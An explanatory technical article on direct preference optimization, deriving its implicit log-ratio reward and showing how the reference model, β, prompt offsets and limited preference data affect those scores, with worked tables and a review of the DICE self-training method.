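# How the reference model shapes the implicit rewards of direct preference optimization

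## How direct preference optimization turns a language model into a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to score responses for quality, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO needs no separate reward model. After training, anyone with access to both the trained model and a fixed reference model can compute a quality score for a response by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it. The score depends on the reference model as much as on the trained model.

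*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training after pretraining into three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. DPO and RLHF are both preference fine-tuning methods.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, where y consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, a_T, is therefore a product:

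π(y|x) = π(a₁|x) · π(a₂|x, a₁) · … · π(a_T|x, a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model and the action is the response. Multiplying the token probabilities quickly produces tiny numbers. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so researchers use its natural logarithm, about −139, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Other things being equal, a longer response has a lower log-probability, which is why SimPO, a later method without a reference model, divides the log-probability by the response's length.

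Developers usually start preference training from a model already fine-tuned on example responses, called the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning). In the standard procedure, they sample two responses to each prompt from this model and ask people which is better. Each judgment gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Anthropic dialogue dataset used in the original DPO experiments contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in such a pair. Sometimes a language model judges the responses instead, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs.

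To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they come about. Most work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which, in a different parameterization, also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

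P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two responses have equal rewards, the probability that the first is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

### The explicit reward model and the penalty on drift

The usual way to estimate the hidden reward is to train an explicit reward model. Its builder takes a language model, often the SFT model, and adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number r(x,y). Training then minimizes, on average over the preference pairs,

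−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the choice people made. It is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Since the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero.

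The second half of RLHF uses these scores to train the policy, with the following objective:

maximize the average of r(x,y) over responses y drawn from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, normally a copy of the SFT model from which training starts, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without this penalty, the policy could drift to strange responses that the reward model no longer scores accurately, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

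Developers have mostly optimized this objective with reinforcement learning, typically using proximal policy optimization (PPO). Throughout training, the policy has to generate new responses and the reward model has to score them, which makes the procedure compute-intensive and often unstable. DPO relies on the fact that the objective has an exact solution that can be written as a formula.

### Deriving the DPO loss

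The KL term is an average over the same responses as the reward, so the two fit under one average. For each prompt, the policy should maximize the average of

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) moves the reward inside the other logarithm. The quantity to minimize is then the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

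This would be a KL divergence if the expression in the denominator were a probability distribution. It is positive everywhere, but its values for all the responses to a prompt do not generally add up to one. The remedy is to divide it by its own sum,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

which goes by the name of partition function. The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

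Z(x) does not depend on π, so the policy can affect only the KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to reinforcement learning work that predates DPO.

A toy case makes the formula concrete. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β is 1.

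| Response | π_ref | Reward r | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.78. Response B becomes more probable than A, although A keeps a good share of the probability because the reference model favoured it. With β at 0.1, the reference model would have much less influence, and B would get more than 99.9% of the probability.

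The last column contains the idea behind DPO. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus 1.33, and 1.33 is log Z. This holds in general: taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So the reward can be recovered from the optimal policy, except for a term that is the same for every response to the prompt (a prompt offset). The derivation does not depend on the responses being text, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also gives it for diffusion models, which include many image generators.

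The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and it cancels:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

What remains is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* and to fit it to the preference pairs. The DPO loss for one pair is

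−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The DPO loss is the loss of the explicit reward model with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the linear layer's output. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress how similar the two kinds of reward model are. Both can be trained from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, and they differ only in how they compute the reward. But the implicit version requires no policy training afterwards, because the trained model is already the optimal policy for the reward it implies.

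DPO performed well in its first experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### What the reference and β do during training

The gradient of the loss shows where the reference model enters. For each pair, a training step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a strength proportional to

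β · σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w)

The reference is frozen, so it affects the step only through the weight on each pair. When training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero and σ equals one half for every pair. From then on, a pair loses weight as the policy moves towards y_w and away from y_l relative to the reference, and gains weight if the policy moves the opposite way. This weighting seems to matter in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, and on summarization the resulting model produced little but the word "when", repeated.

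The coefficient β converts log-ratios into units of reward, as the notation of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes explicit. Assigning 95% probability to the preference for y_w over y_l takes a reward gap of 3, so their log-ratios must differ by 6 at β = 0.5 and by 30 at β = 0.1. A difference of 30 requires the odds of y_w against y_l to rise about ten-trillion-fold over their value under the reference model. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move farther from the reference before the pair's gradient becomes small.

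Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports that Meta also used 0.1 to train its Llama 3 models. The best value may be lower. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several values of β and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The SFT model scored 7.6. After DPO, it scored 14.0 at β = 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only 12.4 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, degenerated altogether at 0.005.

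### Why nobody computes Z(x)

DPO is practical because Z(x) cancels, since computing it for a language model is infeasible. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and it requires the probability and reward of each one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of exactly 100 tokens.

Z(x) is hard to estimate by sampling when β is small. It is the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, so one could draw some responses, score them and take the mean. But at β = 0.1, a response whose reward is higher by 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the average, which therefore depends on very good responses that the reference model almost never produces. Matrenok and colleagues calculated that when rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 requires roughly 10⁴⁰ samples.

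How hard the partition function Z is to estimate depends on the reward, so some methods choose a different reward. Matrenok and colleagues replace a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For continuous rewards, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, so Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) replaces the exponential of the reward with a verifier's output, and training worked about as well when the partition function was estimated from 4 samples per problem as from 128. Neither method helps with a DPO model, because the r in its partition function is the hidden reward behind people's choices, and adding a constant to r for each prompt would leave the probabilities of those choices unchanged.

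### Scoring responses after training

The sample code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss and also returns β(log π − log π_ref) for each response, in a variable named "rewards". Researchers now use this log-ratio score outside training too. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses it to evaluate DPO-trained models alongside explicit reward models, although the developers of some DPO-trained models never clearly documented which reference model they had used. The scoring rule in *Reward Auditor* (2025) omits β log Z(x) when comparing responses to the same prompt, and sets π_ref(y|x) to 1 if the reference model is unavailable, so the score then depends only on the policy's probability.

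Other researchers feed the scores back into training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs by the gap between their two log-ratio scores, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) examines log-ratios as a source of reward for the intermediate steps of a solution. However, the derivation equates the reward with the log-ratio term plus β log Z(x), and in practice people keep only the log-ratio term, which raises the question of how to interpret their scores.

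## What the log-ratio score determines and what it leaves open

Leaving out β log Z(x) cannot change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, because the term is the same for both. It can only change how responses to different prompts compare. Changing the reference model can also reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt, because it shifts each response's score by a different amount.

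### Rewards that differ by a prompt offset

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. This sorts all reward functions into classes. Members of a class give the same probabilities for people's choices, because the offset cancels in every comparison. They also lead to the same optimal policy π*. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β) for every response, and Z(x) changes by the same factor, so π* doesn't change.

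More data of the same kind does not reveal the offset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the offset does not affect preferences under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings of any length, so a ranking of ten responses carries no more information about the offset than a single pair does. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the reward stays underdetermined however many comparisons people make. Only comparisons between responses to different prompts would help, and standard preference datasets have none.

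This is harmless for training a policy, since every reward in the class gives the same policy, but it matters when researchers use the scores as measurements. Lamparth and colleagues study attempts to remove biases from reward models, such as a bias towards long responses. They measure a bias by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as length, over responses to many prompts. Adding a prompt offset changes the fitted weights but not the optimal policy. They call this a problem of gauge, a physics term for a choice of zero point with no physical effect, and give a second version of the measure that the offset doesn't affect. DPO scores have the same problem. Correlating them with length over a whole dataset mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts.

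The unit of reward may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* writes the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + b(x), with b(x) as an explicit prompt offset, and then allows people's choices to be noisier on some prompts than on others. The probability of a choice becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / q(x))

where q(x) is the amount of noise on prompt x. Doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves this probability unchanged, so the choices alone cannot separate a large difference in quality judged carelessly from a small one judged carefully. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by assuming that q(x) is 1 for every prompt.

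### One log-ratio function in each class

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given reference and β, each class contains exactly one function of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in which π is a probability distribution. A DPO model's score is that member of its class. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference to give every response a probability above zero.

Each class of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one log-ratio function. The derivation of DPO gives this function by subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class, which leaves β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). To see that there is no other, suppose the log-ratio functions of two policies π and π′ differ by an offset f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero and the two policies are the same.

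The level of the scores therefore comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Writing s(x,y) for the score, the condition is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x,y)/β) = 1

because each term in the sum equals π(y|x). In other words, the average of exp(s/β) over responses drawn from the reference is 1 on every prompt. No human judgment enters this equation. It holds before training, when all the scores are zero, and it still holds afterwards, whatever the data were.

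The scores for a prompt cannot all be positive, however good the responses are. Scores are also capped. Since no probability exceeds 1, no score exceeds −β log π_ref(y|x). With β at 1, a response to which the reference model gives probability 0.6 can score at most 0.51, whereas a response with probability 0.01 can reach 4.61. So even a very good answer cannot get a high score if the reference model already produces it most of the time.

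Rafailov and colleagues consider the normalization an advantage for training. In reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, leaving β log Z(x) in the reward doesn't change the optimum, but it can make the gradient noisy and training unstable. Some earlier projects subtracted the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample. The log-ratio score already excludes the term, so it needs no such correction.

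The theorem allows π to be any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the correspondence between rewards and policies holds for "tabular" policies, which have a separately adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. A language model computes all its probabilities from one set of parameters, so changing one probability changes others, and the model can represent only some of the score functions that the theorem covers. If it can't represent the function that matches people's preferences, DPO training can at best approximate that function, and the theorem gives no bound on the error.

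### Scoring one policy against two references

A small example shows the two dependences separately. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, β is 1, and the policy π is exactly optimal for the true rewards and the reference π_ref.

| Response | True reward | π_ref | π | Score against π_ref | π_ref′ | Score against π_ref′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.538 | −0.264 | 0.40 | 0.296 |
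| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.209 | 0.736 | 0.45 | −0.768 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.253 | 0.236 | 0.15 | 0.524 |

Here Z is 1.302 and its logarithm is 0.264, so each score against π_ref is the true reward minus 0.264. The scores correctly rank B first and A last, although the policy's probabilities rank A first and B last. The policy is the exact optimum, so this mismatch is not a training failure. The reference made A seven times as probable as B, and with β at 1 a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by only 2.72, so A remains more probable.

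The last two columns score the same policy against a different reference, π_ref′. B, the best response, drops from first place to last. The change follows from an identity:

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref′(y|x)) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref′(y|x))

The last term is 0.560 for A, −1.504 for B and 0.288 for C. Against the original reference, B scores 1 higher than A. Changing the reference raises A's score relative to B's by 2.064, so A then scores 1.064 higher than B. In general, the order of two responses reverses when the change of reference raises the lower-scoring one relative to the other by more than the original gap.

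*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes DPO as raising the log-odds of the preferred response relative to its log-odds under the reference. If the reference already favours the preferred response, training doesn't have to create that preference from scratch, but if it favours the rejected one, training has to overcome those odds. In the example, the policy's odds of B against A are 0.39. That number alone doesn't show whether the policy has moved towards B, because theHTML answer depends on the reference. The policy has moved towards B relative to the original reference, which has odds of 0.14, and away from B relative to the other reference, which has odds of 1.13.

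If two reference models differ on a prompt, switching from one to the other changes the score gap between at least some responses. The switch could shift every score equally only if π_ref/π_ref′ were the same for every response. Because each reference's probabilities sum to one, that ratio would have to be 1, which would make the references identical on that prompt.

The size of the effect depends on β and on the length of the responses. If β is 0.1 and the old reference gives each response token a log-probability 0.1 higher than the new one does, the switch adds 2 points to the score of a 200-token response and 3 points to that of a 300-token response. If the two responses were tied before the switch, this 1-point difference raises the predicted probability that the longer one is preferred from 50% to 73%. The switch can't be detected from the scores alone, because those in the last column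 of the table satisfy the normalization condition for π_ref′ just as the earlier ones satisfy it for π_ref.

### What the average score measures

The definition of the KL divergence directly gives the policy's average score on its own responses:

average score over responses drawn from π = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

On any prompt, the average score of a DPO model's own responses is proportional to the KL divergence between the model and the reference, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on that prompt. Because a KL divergence is never negative, this average is always zero or more, even if all the responses are bad.

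When the reference generates the responses instead, the average score is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the example, the average is 0.072 for the model's responses and −0.064 for the reference's. A DPO model will therefore score its own responses higher on average than those of its reference. This would happen with any two different models, so it is not evidence that training improved the responses.

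A second prompt shows how distance from the reference model differs from response quality. Its responses have the same true rewards as before (0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C), but the reference model already gives B, the best response, the highest probability.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Policy probabilities of A, B, C | 0.538, 0.209, 0.253 | 0.045, 0.733, 0.222 |
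| log Z | 0.264 | 0.800 |
| Score of B | 0.736 | 0.200 |
| Average true reward of the policy's responses | 0.336 | 0.844 |
| Average score of the policy's responses | 0.072 | 0.044 |

The policy's responses to the second prompt are much better, but their average score is lower because the reference model already answered that prompt well, so training had less to change. B has a true reward of 1 on both prompts, but it scores 0.736 on the first and 0.200 on the second. The gap of 0.536 equals the difference in log Z between the two prompts.

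This affects any procedure that applies one threshold to many prompts. A filter that keeps responses with scores above 0.5 would keep B on the first prompt and discard it on the second. Selecting pairs by the gap between their two scores, as in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, avoids this problem because the offset cancels within each pair, but the gap still depends on the reference.

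### Which reward function a policy implies

A policy doesn't need DPO training to have an implicit reward. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, state the relation in general form: for a given reference and β, any policy π is optimal for its own log-ratio score. The check is short. Take another policy q, compute the average score of its responses, and subtract the penalty β · KL(q ‖ π_ref). The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

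−β · KL(q ‖ π)

When the reward is DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), the KL-regularized objective for a policy q equals −β KL(q‖π), which is largest, at zero, when q equals π. This holds however π was trained, even if the preferences were random. A DPO model's optimality for its implicit reward therefore doesn't by itself show whether that reward matches what people want.

For any policy π and any reward function r, there is a reference model that makes π optimal for r. Its probabilities are proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β). Multiplying these by exp(r(x,y)/β) and rescaling gives back π, so π is optimal for r. A policy alone therefore does not determine a reward function.

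The coefficient β sets the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by a number c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. Without β, the policy and the reference model determine the reward only up to a positive factor and an offset that depends on the prompt. Knowing β as well leaves only the offset undetermined.

For users of published models, a missing β is therefore a smaller problem than a missing reference. A wrong β multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same, even across prompts, whereas a wrong reference can change the order within a single prompt.

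### What a finite set of pairs leaves open

The examples assume a policy that is exactly optimal for the true reward, but real training has to find the policy from a limited number of comparisons. In the data used for *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, most prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. A single pair gives information about the difference between two scores, but each prompt has a vast number of other possible responses.

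Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, show that multiplying π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x) by the same number M leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because both log-ratios change by log M and their difference stays the same. They conclude that the optimum is undefined when there are too few constraints, which in their view is almost always the case. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem geometrically. A pair has two unknown probabilities, but minimizing the loss gives only one equation for them, so the solutions lie along a line, with one end at the point where both probabilities are zero. The paper uses this to explain why several research groups saw the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO training.

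Suppose that people compare only B and C on the first prompt, a great many times, and choose B in 62% of cases, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 0.5. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever B scores 0.5 higher than C. All three of these policies meet the condition:

| Policy probabilities of A, B, C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.538, 0.209, 0.253 | −0.264 | 0.736 | 0.236 |
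| 0.900, 0.045, 0.055 | 0.251 | −0.794 | −1.294 |
| 0.100, 0.407, 0.493 | −1.946 | 1.403 | 0.903 |

The first is the optimal policy for the true rewards. The second fits the comparisons just as well but gives the highest score to A, the worst response. Which solution training reaches depends on the starting point, the optimizer and how the network generalizes. A real model is more constrained than this example suggests, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons on other prompts also affect its probability for A. But DPO's derivation doesn't guarantee how the network will generalize from those comparisons. The data directly support the score gap within a training pair, while the scores of all other responses depend on generalization.

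Most pairs also have only one judgment, so the data don't set even a finite target for the gap between the two scores. If that judgment favors y_w over y_l, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that, for an idealized policy trained on finitely many pairs, the loss approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability above zero. That probability can be arbitrarily small, and the rest can go to responses that nobody judged. This holds for any β, even though β was meant to keep the policy near the reference. In practice, developers stop training long before this limit, so the scores depend partly on when they stop.

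Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, compare DPO, which uses a fixed dataset, with a version that draws its pairs from the policy being trained. They show that the two losses differ by a term that vanishes only when the policy matches the distribution behind the dataset, plus a second term that depends on the policy. They infer that DPO aims at a different policy from the π* of its derivation. This inference needs a qualification, because two different losses can be minimized by the same policy. With a tabular policy, unlimited judgments and pairs that cover every response, the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities equal people's actual ones. The policy that achieves this is π*, wherever the pairs came from. The source of the pairs matters when coverage is incomplete or the policy is less flexible, and both are true of language models.

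Some researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by changing the loss. Jiang and colleagues add a term that raises the probability of the examples on which the reference model was trained, which restrains the policy's probabilities as well as their ratios. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the problem "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to the regularizer, the part of the loss that restrains the policy, which DPO oversimplifies. With the complete regularizer, all responses without a judgment have the same ratio of policy to reference probability at the optimum. This shared ratio is a baseline for the judged responses, so their probabilities can no longer rise or fall together without increasing the loss. The complete regularizer requires a sum over all possible responses, which is as infeasible as computing Z(x), so the method approximates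 it.

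## The case for using the log-ratio as a reward model

Researchers who use log-ratio scores as rewards accept these ambiguities because the scores are easy to obtain and, in their view, accurate enough to be useful. Restricting rewards to log-ratios loses no generality, because every class of equivalent rewards contains a log-ratio. Anyone who has trained a DPO model already has the two models needed to compute the score, and needs no further preference data or training. A log-ratio also gives a score for every token, whereas an explicit reward model normally gives one number for the whole response.

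### How a response's score divides among its tokens

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio score is a sum over tokens:

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t β log(π(a_t|s_t₋₁)/π_ref(a_t|s_t₋₁))

Here s_t₋₁ is the prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens, so s₀ is the prompt alone. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets each term by treating every token as a separate action with its own reward r(s_t₋₁, a_t). The reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

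Their derivation uses the value V(s) of an unfinished text, which measures how much reward its continuations offer. If R is the total reward still to come, then

V(s) = β log(average of exp(R/β) over continuations drawn from the reference)

A finished response has a value of zero. When the state contains only the prompt, R is the reward of the whole response, and V(s₀) is β log Z(x).

For each possible next token a, the optimal policy weighs the token's own reward, its probability under the reference and the value of the text that results, s′:

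Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

It then chooses the token with probability π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms and moving the reference to the left-hand side gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in the value of the text. Summing over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt, r(x,y) − β log Z(x), as in the original derivation of DPO.

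### Reading one token's score as credit

Suppose that a model solves a problem in two steps, each of them a single token. It first chooses a sound or a flawed method and then gives an answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 2, the method earns nothing, and β is 1. The reference chooses the sound method half the time. It then answers correctly in 90% of cases after the sound method and in 10% after the flawed one. The value is 1.434 at the prompt, 1.910 after the sound method and 0.494 after the flawed one, so the optimal policy has these scores:

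| Response | Score of method | Score of answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound method, correct answer | 0.476 | 0.090 | 0.566 |
| Sound method, wrong answer | 0.476 | −1.910 | −1.434 |
| Flawed method, correct answer | −0.940 | 1.506 | 0.566 |
| Flawed method, wrong answer | −0.940 | −0.494 | −1.434 |

In the first row, most of the credit goes to the method, although only the answer earned a reward. This is reasonable because the reference model, having chosen the sound method, would probably have answered correctly anyway. In reinforcement learning, working out which actions led to a later reward is called credit assignment.

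However, this credit is relative to the reference. If the reference chose the sound method 95% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the method's score would fall from 0.476 to 0.039. The method would be just as good, but choosing it would be less of an improvement on the reference. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a step is unimportant or that it is important but the reference usually takes it already.

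The score also doesn't show whether people valued the token itself or what it led to. Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every token's reward, where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero for finished responses, changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. It therefore affects neither people's choices between whole responses nor the optimal policy, and the data leave one offset undetermined for every unfinished text, not just one for every prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of equivalent token rewards contains a log-ratio function, so the restriction to log-ratios loses no generality here either. In reinforcement learning, that function is called the optimal advantage, which is the value of choosing a token minus the value of the text before it.

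These results apply to an exactly optimal policy. If DPO training gave every complete response its correct score, the token scores would also be correct, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of every next token. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so how credit is divided among a response's tokens depends on how the network generalizes. According to the 2024 paper, the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

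The paper's evidence that DPO models learn to assign credit sensibly to tokens is a set of examples. In one, a Reddit user asked whether to negotiate a $38,000 job offer after telling an interviewer that they expected $38,000 to $45,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They coloured each token by its log-ratio under a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with the SFT model as the reference. The altered tokens stood out, while the scores of the others changed little. The researchers call the result qualitative and ask for larger studies.

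They also tested the prediction that the continuation with the highest reward, counting both the reference term β log π_ref and the value of the text at the end, is the one with the highest probability under the DPO policy. This is because substituting the log-ratio formula for the reward cancels the reference term. Beam search searches for this continuation approximately, by keeping several promising candidates at each step. On 256 summarization prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a search with five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

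The reference also affects whether good responses have positive scores, so a negative score is not evidence of a bad response. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses before DPO. The average score of a reference's own responses can't be positive, so if the reference has learned to imitate the preferred responses, their average score must fall during training. In the 2024 experiments, the scores of preferred and rejected responses both fell after such fine-tuning, while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the preferred responses kept scores above zero.

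### Training a model on its own rankings

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use whole-response scores to continue training a DPO model without any new human judgments. Their method, DICE, repeats the following steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with its implicit reward, minus a penalty α for every character.
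3. Make a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the pairs from the original DPO training.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, with the current policy as both the starting point and the new reference.

Without the penalty in the second step, the preferred responses in the first round's pairs were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The researchers chose α to bring this difference close to zero, settling on 0.023, which reduced it to −21 characters. The fourth step guards against errors in the implicit reward. For one of the two models, they tried several mixtures and got the best result when half the pairs came from the original data.

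The models were Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows their length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the tendency of automatic judges to favour long answers. Arena-Hard consists of technical problems and, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model as the judge.

| | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
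|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial DPO model | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| After one round of DICE | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| After two rounds of DICE | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |
| Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs | 4.96 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 24.04 |
| Two rounds with the model judging its responses by prompt | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |

More training alone doesn't explain the gains, since two further rounds on the original pairs helped Llama 3 much less and made Zephyr worse. Fresh responses probably account for part of the gains, but the ranking method mattered too, since the model improved less when the researchers prompted it to grade its own responses from 0 to 5 instead.

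The length correction made a large difference. In a first round for Zephyr that used only generated pairs, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 13.32 without the penalty, 18.88 with the chosen α and 14.40 with twice that α. The raw log-ratio was a poor reward here because it ranked responses partly by length, and training on those rankings would have reinforced the bias.

Chen and colleagues also checked the rankings on 500 pairs from the first round. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. They conclude that the implicit reward has an advantage on responses from its own policy, although explicit models trained on abundant data do better over a wider range of tasks. The test probably favours the implicit reward, because each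 pair contains the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked first and last out of 16. The pairs were therefore selected for a large gap in implicit reward, but not for a large gap in the explicit models' rewards.

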